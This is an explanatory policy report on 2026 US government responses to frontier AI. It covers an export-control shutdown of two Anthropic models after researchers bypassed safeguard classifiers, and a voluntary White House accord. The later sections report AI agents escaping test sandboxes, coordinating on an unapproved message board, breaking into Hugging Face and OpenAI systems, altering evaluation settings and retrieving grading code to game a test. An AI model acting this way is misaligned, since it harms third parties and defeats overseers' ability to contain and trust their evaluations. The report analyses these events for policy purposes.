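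Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise modeled on export controls for computer chips, which use public measures such as processor speed. Officials could keep the detailed hacking tests classified but publish a simpler screen, based on computing power or general capability, so that developers would know when to expect a review. The screen would flag some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, as Biden's computing threshold would have done. These errors would matter little if the screen were used only to decide when companies should contact officials.

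### The NSA as rule-maker and judge

The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that the director of the NSA both sets the standard for covered models and decides whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the process has the access and expertise to catch a mistake. For example, a badly designed test could miss models that are dangerous in ways it does not measure. If the people who designed the test also interpret the results, they may never notice the flaw.

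The objection is slightly overstated if IAPS is right that several agencies set the threshold together. But those agencies all belong to the same administration, and the NSA probably has more hacking expertise than the others. The Commerce Department could provide a second opinion, though the order gives it no say over the director's final decision.

The NSA also has its own interest in these models, because it collects foreign intelligence, sometimes by exploiting software flaws, and a model that is good at finding flaws could help it do so. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and accountability gaps in Trump’s new AI executive order* contrasts the NSA's secret judgements with the approval of drugs and vehicles, where agencies publish their criteria and courts or independent experts can eventually examine the records. However, a more open agency with less experience of real attacks might make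 worse judgements.

The federation proposes bringing in outside assessors without publishing the test. It recommends that the Defense Department appoint federally funded research and development centres, which are private or university-run organisations that do long-term work for the government. Candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure facilities and staff who work on AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they would not depend on money from the developers they assessed. Government agencies would still make the final decision, much as they do when outside assessors check cloud services for federal use.

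This would probably help with technical mistakes. It would help less with political pressure, because the centres get much of their work from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An assessor might tell the NSA that its benchmark was flawed but be less willing to say that a designation looked like punishment. Another layer of review would also take time. The federation considers the delay manageable, but a developer planning a launch in a few weeks might disagree, and it can withdraw.

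Its other recommendation concerns trusted partners, for whom the government has published no selection criteria. Early access is valuable because a bank that gets a model a month before its rivals can fix its systems first and may also learn to use the model for other work. *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* quotes Juan Londoño's warning that officials could target companies they were fighting with, which also applied to the choice of partners. An organisation that the government rejects today has no standard to appeal to and may not know that a developer proposed it.

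The federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A criterion might cover companies that run a regional power grid or maintain software that most hospitals use. Officials would still have discretion over borderline cases and could keep the final list confidential. This looks like the easiest of the critics' proposals to reconcile with the case for secrecy, because the criteria would not reveal the NSA's tests or the partners' names.

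## Why did the government restrict Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after release?

The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026, three days after their release, because officials believed people could get past Fable 5's safeguards and use it for cyberattacks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before letting any foreign national use either model. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Lutnick lifted the requirement on 30 June, after the company strengthened Fable 5's safeguards and promised to work more closely with the government.

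### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations to defend their own systems, much as it had done with Mythos Preview in April.

The government helped test Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private testers and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic did not say how many of those hours were the government's. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's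 Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and that they had not objected.

Officials began to have doubts on Thursday 11 June. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and reported it to Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then raised the problem with the White House and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, even though Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy brought it up on a call about something else and told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every company's frontier models. But *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the administration had asked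 Amazon for feedback. According to Axios, at least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic got on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration had tried for hours, starting early that day, to persuade the company to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that the government did not explain. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined three calls with senior officials and argued that the weakness was narrow. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and the models were offline by about 10 p.m.

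| Date in 2026 | Government action | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | None | Released to the public | Released to selected organisations |
| 12 June | Licence required for access by any foreign national | Offline | Offline |
| 26 June | Licence requirement eased for Mythos 5 only | Offline | Approved for more than 100 US institutions |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn for both | Offline until the next day | Back with a set of US organisations |
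| 1 July | None | Public again | Wider access still under discussion |

The licence requirement lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned 19 days after the order. News reports gave different lengths for the restrictions, from two weeks in Fortune (2026) to roughly three in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Lutnick eased the restriction on Mythos 5 two weeks after imposing it, although the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the gap as one week. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Remain Suspended Under US Export-Control Directive* (2026) corrected a false report that Fable 5 had returned on 18 June.

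### How an export can happen inside the United States

US export controls cover goods and technology, including information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. A company can therefore export technology by emailing a blueprint abroad. Under the "deemed export" rule, even releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency.

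For example, if a chipmaker in California shows a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a US work visa, the law treats this as sending the design to India, because the engineer could take the knowledge home. The rule does not apply to US citizens or lawful permanent residents.

Lutnick applied this rule to people using an AI model. He told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving the models to any "foreign person" anywhere, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in News Times. Americans could still use the models legally, but the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

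The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the problem. Reddie (2026) suggests in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that shutting down the models completely may also have served a political purpose. The shutdown made the consequences of the order obvious to every customer.

The order took the form of an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that a named item or transaction now needs an export licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public comment period that normally precedes a new regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has regularly used these letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often before issuing a public rule.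 Those letters usually concern particular customers, and applying one to every foreign national was unprecedented.

Officials can also send an is-informed letter without other departments' agreement. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), told a House committee in July that the Anthropic letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler contrasted this with ordinary licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review.

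The government does not publish is-informed letters, and it does not seem to have published any of its three letters to Anthropic, but journalists obtained them and made their main terms public. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Bloomberg published the 12 June letter four days after it was sent. Several news outlets quoted the 26 June letter, and Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quoted the 30 June letter. The press reports do not include the list of organisations that Lutnick approved on 26 June.

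### The government's reasons

Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the models were dangerous. David Sacks, the president's adviser, gave the fullest public explanation in a post on X the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had broken through the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted model. He said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and that the administration had then acted "reluctantly". He compared the danger to a working "cyber weapon".

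A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt it had "proof". Anthropic's attitude also seems to have bothered officials. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that the government would never have imposed the restrictions if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or paused access.

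Relations between Anthropic and the administration had been deteriorating for weeks. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on Washington Post reporting, write that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations to receive Mythos Preview, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. Other reports named SK Telecom, which said there was no basis for linking it to China.

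The Post also reported that the NSA had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. If so, Amazon's warning may only have settled an argument already under way. Kessler's testimony fits this account. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When a lawmaker asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this kind of assessment was CAISI's job.

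But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), CAISI researchers tested both the original and improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's view, which CAISI may have reached only after the order. The government could also have thought the safeguards strong but still too weak for a model this good at hacking. No public assessment explains how officials weighed these points.

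Critics suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic for its dispute with the Defense Department. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. An official told Axios that other models had not reached the level Mythos had set. The government was probably not trying to cripple the company, since it was willing to restore access within three weeks. But ill feeling may have made officials quicker to act and less willing to accept Amodei's assurances.

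### Was the weakness serious?

Anthropic accepted that Amazon's method worked but argued that it had exposed nothing dangerous. On 12 June it said that the demonstration it had reviewed involved a few minor, already known software flaws. On 30 June it gave a more detailed and slightly more worrying account, saying that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

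Anthropic then gave the same problems to other models and found that many less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. If these results are right, an attacker would have gained little from using Fable 5 for this task.

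Some outside experts supported Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings, because the researchers had asked questions that people defending software normally ask. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* describes an open letter from nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts who wanted the restrictions lifted. The signatories argued that Anthropic's models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

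Anthropic's comparison shows that Amazon's researchers obtained little, but it doesn't rule out that a more determined attacker could have obtained more with the same method. A bypass that works on an easy flaw might also work on a difficult one that only a model like Mythos 5 could find.

Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers and block them. Anthropic sets them to block many requests that are probably harmless as well, which leaves a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Anthropic said Amazon's method had got into this margin but had not reached the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous. The government has not published evidence that the method went further.

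### Would the same standard halt new releases?

Anthropic objected more broadly that applying the government's standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers". The company reasoned that every model's safeguards have some narrow weakness, so if one such weakness justifies a recall, officials could recall any model. Herrera and Nolan report that many AI security experts agree with Anthropic that all current models are vulnerable to some form of jailbreak, and that these experts know of no complete fix.

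However, officials may have meant a narrower standard. The official who spoke to Axios said models at or above Mythos's level would need to go through the administration, which would leave developers free to release weaker models with imperfect safeguards. This rule would not have stopped every release in June 2026, but would have affected more as other companies caught up. OpenAI had nearly done so with GPT-5.5.

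The damage the rule would do also depends on what officials demanded from the models it covered. According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials initially wanted Anthropic to build guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer could have met that demand, so if officials had insisted on it, Anthropic's prediction would have been close to correct for the leading companies. But the government eventually accepted much less.

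### What Anthropic did to restore access

Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington, where they met Commerce Department officials on 15 June. The talks had stalled by the next day. On 18 June, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a shared way to judge how dangerous a jailbreak was.

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. Anthropic's own foreign employees could also use the model again. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time.

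Mythos 5 came back first, although it had fewer safeguards. The government had approved the organisations using it, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. To bring Fable 5 back, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report, and said it stopped that technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the less capable Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

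Along with the technical fix, Anthropic made four commitments to the government:

- give officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, as well as to their safeguards, with Anthropic staff on hand to help with testing;
- tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and let them test the new safeguards it builds in response;
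- provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint research;
- work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It proposed scoring each jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on the first measure because weaker models could do the same work. Officials might have disagreed about the score, but a scale like this would at least have clarified what the dispute was about.

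It is unclear which of these commitments were conditions for lifting the restrictions. Lutnick wrote on 26 June that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", without giving details. Anthropic said some of its commitments continued work it was already doing. No public document explains what would happen if the company broke a commitment, though Lutnick could presumably send another is-informed letter.

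### Did the Commerce Department have the authority?

Legal experts disagreed about the order's legal basis. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thought there was "at least a facially plausible legal framework" for it, but he wrote that the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground".

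According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick relied on two provisions. A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The main legal problem is that using a model may not count as an export. A customer sends a prompt over the internet and receives an answer, while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. BIS issued advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls if the customer received no technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Lutnick sent his letter. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology does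 not count as a release.

In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the bureau's own opinions, because lawmakers sometimes legislate to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

Government lawyers could reply that people can copy much of a model's ability by using it. In distillation, a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering a computer program. The deemed export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. It is therefore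 hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make using a model an export.

Another argument Rozenshtein suggests is that some of a model's answers could themselves be controlled technology. Instructions for building a controlled hacking tool might qualify, and the user clearly receives them. This argument comes closest to the danger officials described, but it does not match what Lutnick did. He restricted the models themselves, whatever the user asked, and did not identify the controlled items their answers might help someone build.

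The government's case is strongest for the model weights. An employee who can copy the weights has access to the technology itself, so barring foreign employees from handling them would fit the deemed export rule fairly well. But a control limited to the weights would not have affected ordinary customers, and Fable 5 could have stayed online.

The order's worldwide reach is also hard to justify. The regulation on military intelligence covers specific countries, but Lutnick's order applied to both a Canadian programmer and a Chinese intelligence officer. Officials could argue that a foreign agent can open an account in any country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials factual grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using this regulation to restrict access for everyone abroad.

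In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican lawmakers also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act sets out for emerging technologies. Kessler later testified that is-informed letters need no interagency review, but that does not fully answer the lawmakers, who were asking about the process for deciding that something is an emerging technology.

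Other objections look weaker. Harvard Law Review notes that export rules exempt widely disseminated software, which might help Anthropic. But the company would struggle to argue both that its customers never receive the model and that it has already published the model. Bullock raised a possible free speech challenge, because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. It is uncertain whether that protection extends to using a private company's model.

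Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company that employs developers in Canada, lost access to Fable 5. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that the company sued the US government in Washington on 23 June. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* summarises the company's argument that no existing export classification covers access to an AI model in the cloud.

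The 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the usual basis for suing an agency, so Legion had to argue mainly that officials had exceeded their powers. Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, which removed the immediate harm. No court appears to have ruled on the legal questions since.

### Did it contradict the order Trump had just signed?

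Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing of new models. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) said this clause "slams the door" on an approval agency for AI. On that reading, a licence requirement in the same month looks like a reversal.

Lutnick's letter did not legally contradict the order. The clause covers only the order's section on voluntary review, and Lutnick relied on the 2018 act instead. The letter also required a licence for foreign access, not for releasing a model to Americans.

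As policy, the restrictions were much harder to reconcile with the executive order. Anthropic could not offer Fable 5 even to Americans until it either found a way to check nationality or satisfied the government. An official told Axios that future models at the level of Mythos would also have to go through the administration, which would be close to the preclearance that the order had disclaimed. The voluntary framework was not due until August, so Anthropic had no written procedure to follow and no criteria to meet.

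The letter also conflicted with the administration's trade policy. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind a Biden rule that put export controls on model weights, saying the rule would have stifled innovation. Two months later Trump created a programme to sell packages of American AI to allies. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) points out that those allies had now seen Washington cut off an American model overnight. According to Bracy, the French presidential candidate Bruno Retailleau said that a country dependent on foreign technology could be "unplugged overnight".

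### What it did to voluntary cooperation

Before the order, Anthropic had done most of what is expected of a developer under a voluntary system. It had let the government test Fable 5's safeguards and told officials when it planned to release the model. It then got a few hours' notice that officials considered the model a national security threat. Other companies could conclude that cooperation won't protect them, and so share less with the government. They might also choose more carefully which outsiders test their models, since the report that led to the order came from one of Anthropic's partners and investors.

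The order also gave companies a strong reason to stay on good terms with the government. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that it amounted to "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not want to defy the White House. In July, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler how the government could get the next developer to come forward. Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary process.

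So far, the pressure seems to have led to more cooperation, including OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 and the later reviews of other companies' top models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the pre-release review "not-so 'voluntary'", a fair description given the threat behind it.

These examples show that companies are still handing over models, but they don't show how frank the companies are with the testers. A developer that fears another is-informed letter could submit its model on time without disclosing a weakness its own staff had found. Public rules would reduce that fear. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a temporary export classification with technical thresholds, so companies would know in advance which models worried the government. Anthropic wanted Congress to go further and give the government power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process "grounded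 in technical facts".

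## What did the government do after AI agents broke into other companies' systems?

The federal government responded mainly with a voluntary pact. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that AI agents had escaped their test environments, and some had entered other organisations' systems. On 29 September, leaders of six technology companies signed the September accord at the White House, promising to control their models better and have outsiders audit those controls. The accord creates no legal duties, and no federal agency appears to be responsible for checking whether companies keep their promises.

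### What the agents did

The best documented break-in happened in July at Hugging Face, the website for sharing models, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with agents that were supposed to be isolated. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents communicated through a message board that OpenAI had not approved, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

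METR concluded that the agents were trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and less to steal the answers. CAISI had already caught models cheating on its own tests, for instance by looking up a solution online. The July agents were also trying to get around a test, but they broke into a real company to do it.

The agents also got into OpenAI's own systems. According to the company's account, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), on 19 July five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers, change evaluation settings and retrieve private grading code. Federal officials often depend on developers' own test results, and a developer can't rely on those results if the model being tested can change the settings.

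Anthropic had more incidents, but they were apparently smaller. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta disclosed its own testing incident in early August. Mascellino also links to a report of an OpenAI incident that apparently involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

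Nearly all of this information comes from the developers. The federal rule that required them to report test results ended in January 2025, so they had some choice about what to disclose. Google and xAI, which also build frontier models, may have had no such incidents, missed them, or not disclosed them. METR's investigation is stronger evidence because it came from outside the company, but it covers only one incident.

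On 29 September, the day of the accord, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The story appeared while chief executive Sam Altman was on stage presenting new products, including more independent agents (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

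### Meetings in August, pressure in September

White House officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and other companies on 4 August to present the August framework. Trump had ordered that framework in June, before the break-in at Hugging Face.

The framework was also poorly suited to the problem. It invites developers to submit nearly finished models for government review in the last 30 days before release, which is too late to prevent agents from escaping during a company's own tests, as these did. Axios reported in August that the framework also had no public guidelines on reporting incidents, such as an agent breaking into someone's network.

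It is unclear whether any federal agency has formally investigated the break-ins. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, and the Justice Department, which prosecutes computer crime, are the most likely to investigate, but neither appears to have announced an inquiry or charges. Both usually keep investigations confidential in the early stages, so one could be under way. California sued OpenAI in November, and European officials have questioned both OpenAI and Anthropic.

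Political pressure grew in September, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about the danger AI posed to humanity. Altman, Musk and Amodei said that AI development needed to slow down. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei published a plan to slow it, and that the industry's proposals depended on cooperation between companies and, to some extent, on government regulation.

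Trump objected, and the White House did not want the United States to lose its lead over China. Two weeks later, he hosted the companies, and they agreed to cooperate on safety standards. The accord's reported terms do not require them to slow down.

### What the September accord contains

Trump published the accord on his Truth Social account, so the public can read it, unlike the August framework or CAISI's testing agreements. The text takes up about a page, and a second page holds the signatures. Besides Trump, the signatories were:

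- Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic;
- Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI;
- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia;
- Elon Musk, for the AI company that news reports variously call xAI, SpaceX or SpaceXAI;
- Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google;
- Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta.

They agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have "four layers of controls and auditing":

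1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
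3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to Mascellino, the accord leaves open whether these measures will eventually become laws or regulations, but the signatories committed to them regardless.

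The clause on unintended hacking is the clearest sign that the break-ins influenced the accord, though on its own it covers something the companies were already trying to do. Deutscher (2026) writes in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that the signatories had already adopted several of the practices and that their guardrails do not always work. In August, OpenAI disclosed that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in had bypassed a mechanism meant to isolate it from the web.

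The second and third layers could therefore make more difference than the first. An auditor who tried to get out of OpenAI's test environment before July might have found the hole before the agents did. The fourth layer could help with the failure the New York Times described, because a board committee that hears from the safety team directly can still act on a warning that executives dismiss.

### Testing, reporting and compliance

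The accord gives the government very little to do. The table compares what the reported terms provide with what they leave out.

| | What the accord provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the company's controls | Government access to models, or a required test before release |
| Incident reporting | Internal teams and auditors report to a board committee | A duty to tell the government, the victims or the public |
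| Compliance | The board committee sees that the company fixes problems | An outside body to check on companies, or a penalty for breaking a promise |

Auditing a company's controls is different from testing its model. An auditor might confirm that a company logs everything its agents do and that staff read the alerts, without learning whether the model could help someone attack a power station. CAISI tests models for that kind of capability, but Mascellino and Deutscher do not mention any role for CAISI in their accounts of the accord.

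An audit's value also depends on who does it and how much they can see. The reported terms do not define an independent auditor, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows how much a capable outsider can learn, but an auditor who saw only a company's written policies would have missed the message board.

A common standard would make it harder for companies to pass off a weak audit as a strong one. Deutscher points to a framework for AI safety audits that the start-up AIUC released in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives at large US firms. The accord leaves the companies to agree on standards at their meetings, so the audited firms will help decide how demanding the audits are.

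Reporting to the board helps a company but does little for anyone outside it. Suppose a developer's agents enter a hospital's network and leave without doing visible damage. Under the accord, the safety team would tell the board committee, which would make sure someone closed the gap. The hospital might never learn that it had a weakness, and other developers might leave the same gap open. Other laws could require the developer to notify someone, but the accord adds no such duty.

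The deadlines the signatories accepted in December make their promises easier to check, because journalists can ask whether a company has appointed an auditor by the agreed date. It will still be hard to tell whether the auditor did a good job unless companies publish the audit results.

### What the order on "super intelligence" does

Trump signed an executive order on terminology the same day as the accord, and some coverage confused the two. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) presents the accord's pages of executives' signatures as part of the order. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) correctly treats the order and the accord as separate documents. *Trump Executive Order Bans "AI" for "Super Intelligence"* (Mills, 2026) gives the order's number as 14434.

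The order tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence", or SI, in their letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says the new term replaces "artificial intelligence", which the administration thinks suggests that the technology merely copies human thought. Existing rules, contracts and grants can keep the old term. Before signing the order, Trump asked his Truth Social followers to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes went to the first.

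The new name could mislead readers. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people, but *AISN #83* points out that the accord uses it for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

For now, the order defines "super intelligence" the same way federal law defines "artificial intelligence". That definition, from the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It includes a bank's credit-scoring program as well as a frontier model.

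The order also gave Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new legal definition for Congress and advise on whether it should replace the existing one. No definition appears to have been made public by early December, though Kratsios may have submitted one privately.

If Congress later required companies to test "super intelligence" before release, a new definition could affect which products the requirement covered. It could be broad enough to include thousands of ordinary products, or so narrow that it might miss a dangerous model. But only Congress can change the statute, and the definition would not create a testing requirement by itself. No reported part of the order requires a developer to test a model, disclose a break-in or hire an auditor.

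### The Super Intelligence Force

At the White House meeting, Trump told reporters that he was considering a ten-person AI safety committee and would name an "AI czar" by the end of the week. By 4 October he had announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is unclear whether the Force replaced the committee or Trump dropped that idea.

Trump wants the Force to ensure that the United States will "continue to lead the world" in AI, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Trump Confirms National Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton As New AI Czar* (2026). Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that the Force will consult AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations. That list includes people an escaped agent could harm, whereas only technology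 executives signed the accord with Trump.

The Force has no power of its own to inspect AI companies, because its members have only the powers of their offices. Clayton's office cannot regulate private businesses. The FTC chairman, who co-leads the Force, has more useful authority because the commission can demand documents and sue.

Clayton's experience as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) from 2017 to 2020 may be more relevant than the job of intelligence director. The SEC enforces rules on audits and disclosure for public companies, so that experience would be useful if the administration ever wanted to turn the accord into a supervised system.

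Little has emerged about the Force's work since October. It does not appear to have published any findings on the break-ins or taken responsibility for monitoring the accord. CAISI officials have been asked to report informally to a White House office, but no report has connected that arrangement to the Force.

### Can companies police themselves?

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. Vice President JD Vance also favoured working with the companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). David Sacks, who still advised Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

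This approach is defensible. Developers know far more about their own test environments than officials do, and can fix a security flaw the day they find it. A federal rule responding to the July break-in might take a year or more to finish, and by then companies could be running agents very differently. Detailed rules could also slow American companies while Chinese competitors carried on.

Companies also have commercial reasons to behave well. Zuckerberg said the aim was to give customers "confidence that the technology works in the way that we intend" (*Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’*, The Hitavada, 2026). A business is unlikely to give an agent access to its accounts if it thinks the agent might attack other companies.

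This incentive is weaker when the harm falls on someone else. If an escaped agent enters the systems of an organisation that isn't the developer's customer, that organisation can't respond by taking its business elsewhere. Competition can also discourage precautions, since a company that spends an extra month securing its test environment may lose customers to one that doesn't.

The administration also relies on existing criminal law. Executive Order 14409 makes it a priority to prosecute people who use AI to break into computers. This approach works against a criminal who sends an agent to rob a bank, but it fits the 2026 break-ins badly.

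The main federal computer crime statute generally requires prosecutors to show that someone meant to gain access without permission. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, but prosecutors cannot charge an agent, and there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI wanted the break-in to happen. The executive order specifically mentions using agents to take data that someone later uses for an unlawful purpose. METR found that the agents were mostly trying to find out how a test was scored, which makes an unlawful purpose harder to show as well. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if executives knew that agents were breaking into other systems and let them continue.

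Consumer protection law may be a better tool for enforcing the accord. The FTC can sue companies for deceiving customers, and has often sued those that broke published privacy promises. If a signatory told customers that an independent auditor had checked its controls when none had, the FTC could treat that as deception. A vague promise, such as a commitment to "robust" controls, would be harder to enforce because the company could argue that it had met its own interpretation.

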